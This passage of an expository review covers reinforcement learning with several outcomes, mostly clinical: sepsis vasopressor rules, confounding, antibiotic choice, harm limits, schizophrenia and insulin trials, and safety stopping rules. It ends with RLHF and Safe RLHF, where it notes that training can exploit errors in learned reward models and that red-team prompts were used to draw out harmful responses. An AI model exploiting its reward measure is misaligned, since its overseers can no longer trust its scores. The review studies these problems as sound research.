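| Death in hospital | 29 (27 to 34) |
| Mean arterial pressure | 32 (29 to 36) |
| SOFA score | 28 (21 to 37) |
| Norepinephrine dose | 35 (26 to 49) |
| Lactate | 25 (22 to 27) |

Few studies with composite rewards give this breakdown, which matters because the total reward can rise while deaths also rise. But the numbers are differences in reward, so 29 for death doesn't mean 29 fewer deaths per hundred patients. The figures for the components also don't add up to the total, which suggests that each has its own scale.

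Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, point out that the reward deducted 20 points for a death and gave 1 point for a reduction in norepinephrine. A patient's record could contain 120 hourly decisions, so small rewards could add up to more than the penalty for death. Discounting makes this worse. With the study's γ of 0.99 per hour, a death at hour 120 deducts only about 6 points when valued at the start of treatment, which is less than seven early hours of falling norepinephrine would add. Murray and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with a penalty for death that the other rewards can't exceed.

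Kalimouttou and colleagues repeated the analysis with equal weights on all five parts, and the result was no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues note that equal weights make death count for even less, so the loss of significance doesn't prove that the original rule was wrong. But the finding does depend on weights that nobody has calibrated against patients' or doctors' priorities, so the earlier dispute over weights applies to it. The result also lost significance when the program made decisions every two hours instead of every hour.

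A second analysis compared hours when the doctor's decision matched the rule with hours when it did not. An odds ratio below 1 means the odds of the outcome were lower in the hours that matched. Two of the outcomes were reported outcomes, meaning they were not part of the reward.

| Outcome | In the reward? | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | Yes | 0.81 (0.73 to 0.91) |
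| Kidney replacement therapy | No | 0.47 (0.46 to 0.49) |
| Mechanical ventilation | No | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |

Kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, does the work of failed kidneys. Outcomes outside the reward are a useful test because training did not directly optimize them. Here the test is only partly independent of the reward, because the SOFA score includes the kidneys and the lungs. A rule that lowers the score may do so by protecting the kidneys, in which case the reward would account for some of the apparent kidney benefit. Ventilation showed no benefit, even though the score also includes the lungs.

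Shirali and colleagues use frequent measurements such as SOFA and lactate only to rule out treatments. Their method first removes treatments that look poor across many different weightings of survival, SOFA and lactate, then trains on survival alone using the remaining treatments. In a simple sepsis simulator, ordinary training on a composite reward was sensitive to the choice of weights. Raising the weight on vital signs from 0.1 to 1 lowered the average score from 2 to −8, worse than training on survival alone. The two-stage method worked across a range of weights.

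In the MIMIC records, the strictest version of the method left about four of the 25 treatments in each state. Its policy had an estimated value of 66, compared with 52 for the doctors, but the standard error was 19, so the difference could easily be noise. The remaining treatments included the doctor's actual choice only 49% of the time. Either doctors often chose poorly or the first stage often removed good treatments, and the records don't show which.

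### Confounding affects every outcome

The kidney result in OVISS would be important if following the rule caused it. The main alternative explanation is confounding, in which another factor influences both the treatment and the outcome. In hospitals, that factor is often how ill the patient is.

Suppose a drug has no effect. A hospital has 1,000 mildly ill patients and 1,000 severely ill ones, and doctors give the drug to 20% of the first group and 80% of the second. Among the mildly ill, 10% need kidney replacement and 20% die. Among the severely ill, 40% need kidney replacement and 50% die.

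| | Received the drug | Did not receive it |
|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill patients | 200 | 800 |
| Severely ill patients | 800 | 200 |
| Needed kidney replacement | 34% | 16% |
| Died | 44% | 26% |

The useless drug appears to double the need for kidney replacement and to raise deaths by about 70%. In this example, confounding distorts the auxiliary outcome more than the main one because kidney replacement depends more strongly on severity than death does.

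Something similar happens in real records. *Early adjunctive vasopressin was not associated with a lower 7-day risk* (Zhang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) studied patients with cirrhosis, a severe liver disease, who were receiving norepinephrine. It used newer MIMIC data and a second database, both of which OVISS had also used. Among 1,086 MIMIC patients, 33.2% of those who received vasopressin within six hours later needed kidney replacement therapy, compared with 22.3% of the others. The odds ratio was 1.74, which seems to show clear harm. But the patients who received vasopressin early also had lower blood pressure, higher lactate and worse liver function. After weighting to make the groups comparable, the odds ratio fell to 1.37, with an interval from 0.83 to 2.26. In the second database, it fell from 1.69 to 1.10.

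These results don't directly contradict OVISS, which studied different patients and measured whether doctors followed a rule, not whether they gave vasopressin early. But they show how much an estimate for kidney replacement can change once the analyst accounts for severity. Unrecorded differences could raise or lower it further.

The assumption of no hidden confounding must hold separately for each outcome, so analysts have to choose adjustment variables with each one in mind. An analyst who lists the factors that affect death might leave out mild, long-standing kidney disease. If doctors consider that disease when choosing a vasopressor, the estimate for death could be nearly right while the estimate for kidney replacement therapy is badly wrong.

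One check compares the weighted groups on every recorded factor, though groups that match on these may still differ on unrecorded ones. Zhang and colleagues accepted differences of up to a tenth of a standard deviation. *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes* (2026) extends this kind of check to policies that make many decisions in a row and applies it to sepsis treatment.

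Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to explain their result. Their measure, the *E-value*, is

E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)),

where RR is the risk ratio, inverted if it is below 1. Death was common in these patients, so the usual approximation takes the square root of the odds ratio. This gives RR = 1/√0.81 = 1.11 and E = 1.46. A factor that made patients 1.46 times as likely to receive care matching the rule, and 1.46 times as likely to survive, could therefore account for the whole association. (Strictly, the second ratio applies to the risk of death.) A factor of about 1.27 would be enough to bring the edge of the confidence interval to "no effect". The data did not include when patients received antibiotics or when doctors brought the source of infection under control, and either could plausibly matter that much.

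The study also tested two associations that should not exist. The first, between following the rule and dying in an odd-numbered rather than an even-numbered hour, had an odds ratio of 1.17 (0.94 to 1.44). The second, between mortality and a mechanical policy of starting vasopressin two hours after the onset of shock, had an odds ratio of 1.10 (0.94 to 1.30). Neither differs significantly from 1, but both intervals include 1.23, the inverse of the main result's odds ratio, so the tests were too imprecise to rule out a bias of that size.

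By the same approximation, the E-value for kidney replacement is about 2.3, so explaining that result away would take a stronger factor. But kidney replacement is itself a treatment, and hospitals differ in how readily they start it. Patients who die early also never receive it, so a treatment that killed patients quickly could appear to protect their kidneys. Zhang and colleagues therefore also report how many patients died before needing kidney replacement. The interval in OVISS, 0.46 to 0.49, also looks too narrow. Roughly 1,500 patients in the external data began kidney replacement after the onset of shock, and a simple comparison with that many cases would give an interval of about 0.42 to 0.52 at best.

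Randomised trials support a smaller kidney benefit. *The effects of vasopressor choice on renal outcomes in septic shock* reviews trials that compared vasopressin with norepinephrine. In one trial of 409 patients, 25% of those given vasopressin and 35% of those given norepinephrine needed kidney replacement therapy, an odds ratio of 0.63 (0.41 to 0.96). Zhang and colleagues add that a pooled analysis of individual patients showed only a modest reduction, which depended on how the analysts handled the data.

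For mortality, Murray and colleagues cite a pooled risk ratio of 0.95 (0.87 to 1.04) from trials of vasopressin and similar drugs, and regard the benefit in OVISS as larger than expected. The trials don't exclude a benefit of that size, since the OVISS odds ratio of 0.81 corresponds to a risk ratio of about 0.90, which is within the interval. But those trials did not test when to start the drug. The VASSPR trial, described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, tests this by assigning hospitals to start vasopressin at either a low or a high dose of other vasopressors. In November 2026, *Septischer Schock* in Deutsches Ärzteblatt reported that earlier vasopressin does not lower mortality in septic shock. That weakens the case for starting early in general, although the OVISS rule considers more of the patient's condition than a single dose threshold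 does.

### Records that reveal the result of every option

Laboratory tests remove most of the problem for urinary tract infections, which are common. A laboratory can grow the bacteria from a woman's urine sample and test several antibiotics on them. The results take days, so the doctor has to choose a drug before seeing them. The record later shows which of the tested drugs the bacteria could resist, including drugs the patient never took.

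Boominathan, Oberst and colleagues (2020), in *Treatment Policy Learning in Multiobjective Settings with Fully Observed Outcomes*, used 15,806 samples from 13,682 women at two Boston hospitals. They considered four antibiotics, two first-line and two second-line. The second-line drugs act on a broader range of bacteria and work more often, but heavy use of them breeds resistance and they carry a higher risk of side effects. The reward for choosing a drug was

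ω × (1 if the drug works) + (1 − ω) × (1 if it is a first-line drug).

Boominathan and colleagues trained policies with different values of ω on samples from 2007 to 2013, then tested them on 3,941 samples from 2014 to 2016. Each infection involved only one decision, so this is the simplest case of reinforcement learning.

| | Ineffective drug | Second-line drug |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 11.9% | 33.6% |
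| Policy that uses second-line drugs nearly as often as doctors | 8.9% | 30.4% |
| Policy that rarely uses second-line drugs | 10.7% | 0.9% |

Both policies did better than the doctors on both outcomes. Boominathan and colleagues could check this without importance weights or assumptions about why doctors chose as they did, because they could look up whether the bacteria resisted the recommended drug. An earlier method that only minimised predicted resistance rarely chose an ineffective drug but gave second-line drugs to almost everyone, which shows why they also tracked second-line drug use.

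Moving from the policy in the table's second row to the one in the third avoids 29.5 second-line prescriptions per 100 patients but adds 1.8 ineffective prescriptions, a ratio of about 16 to 1. The two policies score equally when ω is 0.94.

The program could also leave a case to the doctor, and it received a small bonus for doing so. When it left 45% of cases to doctors, its recommendations in the rest reduced ineffective treatment by 2.0 percentage points compared with the doctors' choices. When it left 85%, the reduction was 3.1 points. A hospital could therefore limit the number of alerts and still use the program where doctors most often choose badly.

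The laboratory results don't show whether a patient recovered, had an allergic reaction or stopped taking the pills. A doctor who avoided a first-line drug because of an allergy would look wasteful in this comparison. The study also left out women who had no laboratory test, and their infections may respond differently. It treated the use of second-line drugs as a proxy for future resistance, which it did not measure.

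### Harm to an individual patient

A researcher could use the antibiotic records to count the women for whom the doctor's drug would have worked and the policy's drug would not. Researchers can't count such cases for most treatments, because each patient receives only one of the options.

*Offline Policy Evaluation and Learning with Harm Constraints* (Chaoge, Yang and colleagues, 2026) defines harm in this individual sense. Let *Y*₁ be a patient's outcome with treatment and *Y*₀ the same patient's outcome without it, where higher is better. The treatment harms the patient if *Y*₁ < *Y*₀. The *harm rate* is the proportion of patients harmed, and the *harm quantity* is the average loss across all patients, counting zero for those not harmed. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected reward among those that keep one or both measures below a limit.

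Even a perfect randomised trial can't reveal the harm rate. Suppose a very large trial finds that 60% of patients recover with a drug and 50% without it. Both columns below fit that result exactly.

| Among 100 patients | Nobody harmed | Many harmed |
|---|---|---|
| Recover either way | 50 | 10 |
| Recover only with the drug | 10 | 50 |
| Recover only without the drug | 0 | 40 |
| Recover neither way | 40 | 0 |

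The harm rate could be anything from 0% to 40%, and enrolling more patients would not narrow the range. Recording more about each patient can narrow it, if the extra information helps predict who recovers. Earlier researchers limited the worst case, here 40%, but this is so cautious it can rule out very useful treatments.

Chaoge and colleagues obtain a single figure by adding an assumption. They suppose that each patient has a hidden trait *U*, such as physical resilience, that affects the outcome in the same way with or without treatment:

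*Y*ₜ = μₜ + σₜ*U*,

where *t* is 1 with treatment and 0 without it, μₜ is the average outcome for patients with the same recorded characteristics, σₜ is its standard deviation, and *U* follows a standard normal distribution. The harm rate among such patients is then

Φ((μ₀ − μ₁) / |σ₁ − σ₀|),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If treatment raises the average by 2 and the standard deviations are 3 with treatment and 1 without, the harm rate is Φ(−1), or 16%. If the two outcomes were instead independent, the same data would imply 26%, and if they moved in exactly opposite directions, 31%. When the two standard deviations are equal, the model implies that a treatment with any average benefit harms nobody in the group.

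No data can show which of these is right, because the assumption concerns two outcomes that never occur together. Chaoge and colleagues acknowledge this and say the model has to be justified by medical knowledge. They think it suits stable traits such as genetic susceptibility, but may fail when treatment introduces a new way for patients to differ. An allergic reaction to a drug is one example, and drug side effects are often of this kind.

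Chaoge and colleagues tested the method on two datasets with simulated outcomes, so that the true harm was known. In the first, based on 672 children in a study of home visits, a policy that only maximised reward harmed 13.8%. With a limit of 3%, the method reduced this to 5.0% and gave up about 6% of the gain in reward. In the second, based on records of twin births, a 2% limit reduced the harm rate from 9.2% to 4.6%. Both rates stayed well above the limit because training applied it to an estimate of the harm rate. Chaoge and colleagues suggest applying it to an upper confidence bound instead, which is similar to the safety test in a Seldonian algorithm. Such a bound would account for sampling error but not for a mistaken assumption about *U*.

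When the link between a patient's two outcomes in the twins data was weakened, the average gain in reward fell by a third compared with the unconstrained policy and varied enormously between runs. The paper describes the method's performance as stable, which is hard to reconcile with that result.

Whether a policy should limit this kind of harm is also debatable. Chaoge and colleagues compare a treatment that helps 70% of patients and harms 20% with one that helps 40% and harms nobody, and consider the second clearly better when the stakes are high. But if the gains and losses are equally large, the first treatment does more good on balance, and a patient who doesn't know in advance which group they are in has better prospects with it. A doctor who thinks causing an injury is worse than failing to prevent one can more easily defend the second.

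A limit on a named harm, such as the proportion of patients who need kidney replacement, avoids the unverifiable assumption because it relies on comparing rates between groups, which a randomised trial can measure directly. However, it can't guarantee that no patient would have been better off with the other treatment.

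## Clinical trials: side effects and burden in real patients

Randomly assigning treatment in a trial avoids most of the confounding found in hospital records, because the groups differ only by chance at the start. The investigators also set the probability of each treatment, so analysts don't have to estimate it. Some trials randomise the same patients more than once, for example to a first drug and then, if it fails, to a second. Data from these trials suit reinforcement learning because they include the outcomes of a sequence of decisions.

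### The best treatment for every weighting

Random assignment doesn't settle how much weight gain a patient should accept in return for fewer symptoms. Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy (2012), in *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions*, leave that question open and work out the best treatment for every possible answer. With two outcomes, the reward is

(1 − δ) × first outcome + δ × second outcome,

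where δ runs from 0 to 1. At the last decision, each treatment's expected reward is a straight line in δ, and the best treatment is the one whose line is highest. They illustrate this with four treatments.

| Treatment | Value if only the first outcome counts | Value if only the second counts | Best when δ is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | Below 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.43 to 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.7 | Above 0.75 |
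| 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 | Never |

The lines for treatments 1 and 2 cross where 0.8 − 0.6δ = 0.5 + 0.1δ, which gives δ = 0.43. Treatment 4 is worse than treatment 2 on both outcomes. A treatment can also fail to be best at any weight without being worse than another treatment on both outcomes, as the medium dose did in the dosing example, so a treatment that is never best can still be a reasonable choice.

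The program works backwards through the earlier decisions. The best later treatment changes with δ, so the expected reward from the later stage, plotted against δ, is a series of connected straight segments. The program adds this to the reward from the first stage and again finds the highest line at each δ. The number of segments can grow exponentially with the number of decisions.

A patient doesn't need to know what δ means to choose a treatment. *Efficient RL with Multiple Reward Functions for Randomized Clinical Trial Analysis*, by Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, suggests advising a patient to take a treatment if they would give up as many as 7 points of symptom relief for 1 point of better functioning. In the table, treatment 2 suits someone who would give up between 0.75 and 3 points of the first outcome for 1 point of the second. A patient who would give up close to 3 points can see that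 treatment 3 is nearly as good and choose based on something else, such as cost.

Lizotte and colleagues applied the method to CATIE, the schizophrenia trial that Laber and colleagues used for their set-valued rule. Lizotte's group scored symptoms and body mass index as percentiles.

| Decision | Best if only symptoms count | Best if only weight counts | Never best |
|---|---|---|---|
| First drug | Olanzapine | Ziprasidone | Perphenazine, quetiapine |
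| Second drug, after side effects | Olanzapine, or risperidone if symptoms are mild | Ziprasidone | Quetiapine |
| Second drug, after the first did not work | Clozapine | Any of olanzapine, risperidone or quetiapine | None |

The last row groups three drugs because few patients got that far. Clozapine stayed the best choice at that point unless the patient cared strongly about weight.

They then added quality of life as a third outcome. For most patients who had already tried one drug, the recommendation depended on how important it was to avoid weight gain, and hardly at all on the relative importance of symptoms and quality of life. Drugs that relieve symptoms probably improve quality of life too. For the first drug, however, the "never best" list became empty, because perphenazine and quetiapine were now the best choice for some patients under some weightings of the outcomes. A hospital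 that had dropped them after the two-outcome analysis would have dropped them too soon. Neither analysis scored new cases of tardive dyskinesia, a movement disorder that these drugs can cause.

The units also matter. With percentiles, δ = 0.5 means that one point of symptoms is worth one point of body mass. Lizotte and colleagues multiplied the body mass score by 50 to show the effect of a badly chosen scale. In the four-treatment example, the same change would shrink the range of δ that favors treatment 2 from 0.43–0.75 to about 0.015–0.057. The order of the treatments would stay the same, and the exact method would still find treatment 2, but an analyst who tried δ in steps of 0.1 would miss it.

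The analysis gives no margins of error and doesn't correct for missing data. Laber and colleagues' wide interval for olanzapine's effect on symptoms suggests that the true boundaries between drugs could be far from the estimated ones.

### Limiting the risk at each step

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, use trial data to learn a rule with a separate limit on harm at each decision. If *Y*ₜ is the benefit at step *t*, *R*ₜ the harm and τₜ the limit, the problem is to

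maximise E[Σ *Y*ₜ] subject to E[*R*ₜ] ≤ τₜ at every step.

To estimate the harm a rule would cause at step *t*, researchers take the patients who happened to receive the treatment the rule recommends and divide each one's harm by the probability of receiving that treatment. Suppose a coin toss decided the treatment of 200 patients, and 100 of them received what the rule recommends. If those 100 had 40 episodes of low glucose, dividing by the probability of 1/2 doubles the count to 80, and the estimate is 80 / 200 = 0.4 episodes per patient.

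This calculation needs only the current step's probability because Liu and colleagues assume that harm at each step comes from the current treatment alone. Without that assumption, the weights would multiply across steps, as in importance sampling. The assumption is reasonable for low blood sugar caused by today's insulin, but wrong for toxicity that builds up. Repeated episodes of low blood sugar can also dull a patient's warning symptoms, which raises the later risk. In such cases, the true harm could be above or below the limit.

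The assumption also allows the program to solve one step at a time:

1. Start with the last decision. Look for a boundary between patients who should get one treatment and those who should get the other, giving more weight to patients with better outcomes.
2. Accept only boundaries whose estimated harm is within the limit. Patients just outside the group that a treatment suits count partly towards its harm, which makes the estimate slightly cautious.
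3. Move back one decision and add the benefit that each patient can expect under the later rule. If a patient's later treatment differed from the rule, use a prediction of that benefit so that the patient's data still count.

The best rule gives the stronger treatment to patients whose extra benefit per unit of extra harm is above some threshold. If this ratio varies smoothly from patient to patient, the program can set the threshold so that the harm exactly meets the limit, without the lottery that the two-dose example required.

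In a simulation with 400 patients and a harm limit of 1.4 at both steps, the median harm was 1.40 at the first step and 1.41 at the second, and the benefit was 2.3. A similar method without limits achieved a benefit of 3.3, with harms of 2.7 and 2.1. Liu and colleagues also prove that, in favourable conditions, the error in benefit shrinks with the cube root of the number of patients and the excess harm with the square root, so halving them takes eight and four times as many patients, respectively. The bound on the error in benefit also grows exponentially with the number of steps, while the bound on excess harm doesn't. In a long course of treatment, the limits could therefore determine most decisions.

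### What the limits changed in a diabetes trial

Liu and colleagues applied the method to DURABLE, a trial of insulin in people with type 2 diabetes who were already taking tablets. The investigators first randomly assigned patients to either glargine, a long-acting insulin given once a day, or a mixed insulin given twice a day. After 24 weeks, patients whose HbA1c was still above target entered a second randomisation between more intensive regimens. The analysis covered 579 of these patients and 781 who had reached the target and stayed on their first insulin.

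The benefit was the fall in HbA1c, and the harm was the number of hypoglycaemic episodes per four weeks. Liu and colleagues took the logarithm of this number because it was extremely large for a few patients. On that scale, going from 20 episodes to 40 adds no more harm than going from one to two, so the limit on harm is least sensitive to additional episodes in the patients who have the most.

They learned the rule on half of the patients and tested it on the other half, repeating this for 100 random splits. The table shows median results for the test patients.

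| Limit in the first 24 weeks | Limit afterwards | Fall in HbA1c (percentage points) | Harm in the first 24 weeks | Harm afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.71 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 1.005 | None | 1.62 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 0.893 | None | 1.60 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 1.005 | 0.334 | 1.55 | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| 0.893 | 0.334 | 1.47 | 0.84 | 0.31 |

Without limits, the rule started everyone on the mixed insulin and moved those who needed more to a mix given three times a day. With a first limit of 1.005, about half started on the mix. This reduced the harm by 11%, but HbA1c fell by 0.09 points less.

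Under the later limit, the rule was less selective and switched every patient who needed more insulin to a basal-bolus regimen, which combines long-acting insulin with doses at meals. The harm fell to 0.31, below the 0.334 that the limit allowed. The program probably found too little difference between patients to assign them different regimens.

The medians are all within the limits, but the results varied between splits. In half of the splits, the later harm was at least 0.033 away from the median of 0.311. If the variation was symmetrical, the later harm was above 0.344 in about a quarter of the splits, which exceeds the limit of 0.334. Some of these breaches will reflect noise in the test patients' data.

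The limit also changed who got the stronger treatment. Under the first limit of 1.005, the rule started 63% of patients with an HbA1c between 7 and 8% on the mix, but only 46% of those between 9 and 10%. Liu and colleagues consider this sensible because the mix causes more episodes of low blood sugar in less healthy patients. But patients with high HbA1c also have the most to gain from lowering it, and a clinician might prefer to offer them the mix with closer monitoring, an option the rule did not include.

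### Insulin policies tested on new patients

A re-analysis estimates what a rule would have done for past patients. Few prospective trials have used such a rule to treat new patients. *Metabolic Responses to Exercise and Nutritional Strategies in Type 1 Diabetes* describes reinforcement learning for mealtime insulin as an emerging research tool, not an established part of care.

In the 16-patient trial by Wang and colleagues, the reward itself penalised low glucose. Each reading scored between −1 and 1. A reading of about 112 mg/dL scored 1, readings of 70 and 180 scored 0, and anything below 70 or above about 219 scored −1. (These figures use the standard form of the risk formula, since the published version omits a pair of brackets.) A reading of 35 therefore scored the same as one of 65 or 230, so once glucose was below 70, the program received no further penalty for letting it fall lower.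 The discount of 0.9 per period also made next-day lows count for much less than immediate ones.

As a second safeguard, training penalised the program for departing from the doses doctors had prescribed, which kept it from making extreme recommendations.

In measures outside the reward, high glucose fell over the five-day treatment without a visible increase in low glucose. Sensor-measured time below 70 mg/dL was 1.2% on the first day and 1.3% on the last, while time above 250 mg/dL fell from 10.6% to 0.9%. Glucose also became slightly less variable. But the hospital served standard meals and scheduled no exercise, and there was no control group, so some of the improvement could be due to the hospital stay.

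Jafar, Kobayati and colleagues (2024), in *Personalized insulin dosing using reinforcement learning for high-fat meals and aerobic exercises*, studied situations that the hospital trial avoided. People with type 1 diabetes need more insulin for a fatty meal and less when they exercise after a meal, but the right adjustment differs from person to person, so the program learns it for each user. Syfrah's *NCT05041621*, a copy of the trial's registry entry, gives a target of 15 participants. The harm to watch for depends on the situation. Too small an adjustment causes high glucose after a fatty meal but low glucose after exercise, and an average over all meals could hide both errors.

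In the best randomised comparison, *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (2025), Ying, Fan and colleagues tested a related system, a machine-learning program for insulin doses that they don't describe as reinforcement learning. Their team overlaps with Wang's. They randomly assigned 149 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes to five days of doses from either the program or senior specialists.

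| | Program | Specialists | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | 76.4% | 73.6% | 2.7 points (−2.7 to 8.0) |
| Time from 54 to 70 mg/dL | 3.3% | 3.1% | 0.2 points (−1.3 to 1.8) |
| Severe hypoglycaemia | None | None | – |

Ying and colleagues decided in advance that the program would count as "non-inferior" if its time in range was at most 6 percentage points worse, and it met that standard. They set no margin for low glucose and treated that result as exploratory. Its interval includes an increase of 1.8 points, which would raise time between 54 and 70 mg/dL from about 3% to about 5%, above the American Diabetes Association's 4% ceiling for all time below 70. Future trials should set a margin for the main harm as well as for the benefit.

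Pooling trials like these to get a larger sample would be risky. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems*, a review of randomised trials, warns that "AI-assisted" covers very different methods. For example, one pilot crossover trial compared a neural network with the established algorithm in an artificial pancreas, a pump that adjusts insulin automatically. According to *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, patients' glucose was below 70 mg/dL for 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the established algorithm. This result is reassuring about the network, but it isn't evidence about a program that advises doctors on injections.

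### Messages as a burden

Health apps can cause a milder side effect by pestering people with messages. REINFORCE, a 2024 trial of medication reminders, and Oralytics, a trial of toothbrushing prompts, both used reinforcement learning to choose messages. The Oralytics reward included a penalty for the burden of messages.

An invented example shows how such a penalty works. Suppose a prompt makes someone brush for 10 seconds longer tonight but also makes later prompts easier to ignore, which reduces brushing by a total of 15 seconds over the next week. A program that counts only tonight's brushing will send a prompt every night. If the designer subtracts 15 seconds for every prompt, the program will send none. But if prompts lose their effect only when someone has received them on most nights recently, a penalty applied only then lets the program still send occasional prompts.

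This penalty is needed because the program doesn't look far ahead. A program that looked a week ahead could instead learn about the lost brushing from its own data. Annoyance is a separate outcome that brushing data can't reveal, since someone may brush perfectly and still resent every message. To measure it, the designer has to ask users, or count how many mute the app or leave the study. People who leave also stop supplying data, so data from the remaining users can make the messages look more welcome than they are.

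Recording information is a burden too. Jafar and colleagues' app uses the carbohydrate and fat content of meals and the type and timing of exercise, much of which the user has to enter. Users who tire of this and skip entries will get worse recommendations, so a trial should report both users' glucose levels and how often they skip entries.

### Harms that a small trial will miss

None of the 75 patients given the program by Ying and colleagues had a severe episode, but by the calculation used earlier for the 16-patient trial, the true rate could still be as high as 4% per five-day stay. A harm that affects one patient in a thousand would most likely not occur in all these insulin trials combined.

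The evidence is also limited because the trials excluded many people at higher risk from a wrong dose. Ying and colleagues excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, and both hospital trials excluded pregnant women and patients awaiting surgery. Five days is also too short to detect weight gain or excess deaths like those in ACCORD, which emerged over years.

Researchers often have to use patient records to study harms that develop slowly. *Nonparametric Efficient Estimation of Dynamic Treatment Regimes with Competing Risks* (Shah, Carbone and colleagues, 2026) studies bisphosphonates, drugs that prevent fractures in people with osteoporosis. Long-term use slightly raises the risk of a rare thigh bone fracture, so doctors may pause treatment after three to five years. A trial with a separate group for every possible schedule would be impractical. But even in a database of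 millions of patients, the number left to compare falls quickly as patients depart from the schedule, leave the health system or die.

Deaths need particular care. Suppose 10% of patients die each year and 2% of the survivors have a fracture. Over five years, 7.1% of the original patients will have a fracture. An analyst who treats the dead as if they had only moved away will get 9.6%, which is what the risk would be if nobody died. The correct figure can also mislead, as with kidney replacement in septic shock. If a treatment raised yearly deaths to 30%, the five-year fracture risk would fall to 3.8% because more patients would die before having a fracture.

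### Who watches, and what stops the program

In both hospital insulin trials, a doctor checked each recommended dose before the patient received it, so the results describe the program and the doctors together. Doctors accepted 90.2% of the recommendations in Wang and colleagues' trial and 98.9% (752 of 760) in Ying and colleagues' trial. These high rates may mean that the doses were good or that busy doctors checked them lightly. An independent review of accepted doses would help to tell which.

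Patients in both trials also wore continuous glucose sensors, but doctors did not use the readings to choose doses, and Wang and colleagues left the sensors' alarms off. This made the sensor data a fair measure of the program's performance, but it meant that low glucose at night could be recorded without anyone treating it. A hospital that used such a program routinely could turn the alarms on.

A doctor who reviews one dose at a time can catch a dangerous order but is unlikely to notice that episodes of severe low blood sugar have become twice as common, because that requires counting them. In large trials, an independent safety board counts such events and compares the groups at intervals, as ACCORD's board did with deaths.

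The board or hospital should decide in advance how many severe episodes will stop the program. For example, if 1% of patients normally have a severe episode, the rule might be to halt if ten episodes occur among the first 500 patients.

| True rate | Chance of halting at 10 episodes | Chance of halting at 8 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (no added harm) | 3% | 13% |
| 2% | 54% | 78% |
| 3% | 93% | 98% |

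The stricter rule detects a doubling of harm more often, but it also stops a harmless program about one time in eight. Stopping does little harm if doctors can go straight back to their usual dosing, which favors the stricter rule here. A single death or coma should prompt a review whatever the count.

Counting harms becomes harder after a trial ends. There is no longer a control group, so the hospital has to compare its count with an expected rate, and that rate changes if the program starts treating sicker patients. Voluntary reports of harm from other hospitals help identify new problems, but they rarely include the number of patients treated, which is needed to calculate a rate. If the developer retrains the program, or it keeps learning from new patients, the policy changes and earlier safe results become weaker evidence of its safety. The hospital should then restart the count and bring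 back the closer checks it used at launch.

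## Language models: training experiments and a withdrawn release

No instrument measures the quality of a written answer the way a glucose sensor measures blood sugar for an insulin program, so developers of language models usually learn the reward from people's judgements. Auxiliary outcomes such as harmful advice or flattery also need learned measures. Training can exploit errors in any of these measures, including the reward.

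### A reward learned from comparisons

A language model is a policy whose state is the user's prompt and whose action is the response. Developers first teach it to follow instructions by showing it good responses. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people then compare pairs of responses to the same prompt. A second network, the *reward model*, learns a score *R* that predicts their choices:

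P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*R*_A − *R*_B)).

If A scores one point more than B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 73%, and with a two-point gap it is 88%. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the starting model. They measure the distance by KL, the measure of changed probabilities that Constrained Policy Optimization also uses for its trust region. They add the penalty because the reward model was trained on only certain kinds of response, and its scores for unfamiliar ones may be badly wrong.

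In language model training, a second outcome can have any of the three roles from the insulin example, but unlike in that example, someone first has to build a measure of it.

### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) combined this kind of training with a constrained Markov decision process, and believe they were the first to do so. Their raters labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. For a question about how to become a serial killer, a detailed, well-organised answer ranks above a refusal for helpfulness but below it for harmlessness.

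Raters who can give only one overall preference must each decide how to weigh helpfulness against safety, and they decide differently. They agreed with one another 61.7% of the time on a single preference, compared with 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety when they judged the two separately.

Dai and colleagues trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a *cost model* on the harmlessness rankings. Rankings show only which of two responses is worse, so they provide no natural place to set a limit. The cost model was therefore also trained on the safety labels, which set the zero point so that a response with a cost above zero is probably harmful and one with a cost below zero is probably safe.

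They first wrote the limit as a cost of at most zero for every response to every prompt. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so they replaced it with a limit on the average:

maximise E[*R*] subject to E[*C*] + *d* ≤ 0,

where *d* is a safety margin. A Lagrange multiplier, adjusted during training, sets the price of harm. Like the other limits on averages described earlier, this one allows some clearly harmful responses if the rest are safe enough.

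Dai and colleagues started from Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and ran the whole process three times. From the second round, they attacked the model with prompts designed to draw out harmful responses and added the prompts that worked to the training set. On a separate set of test prompts, the share of responses that human raters labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The test prompts focused on dangerous subjects, so neither figure shows how often the model would respond harmfully in everyday use.

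Helpfulness improved as well. In comparisons by human raters, the final model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, this means raters would prefer the final model about 89% of the time for helpfulness and 80% for harmlessness.

The human labels matter because the cost model made too many errors to confirm that only one response in 40 was harmful. It classified 95.6% of held-out responses correctly in the first round, but only about 85% in the later rounds, after the attacks had begun.

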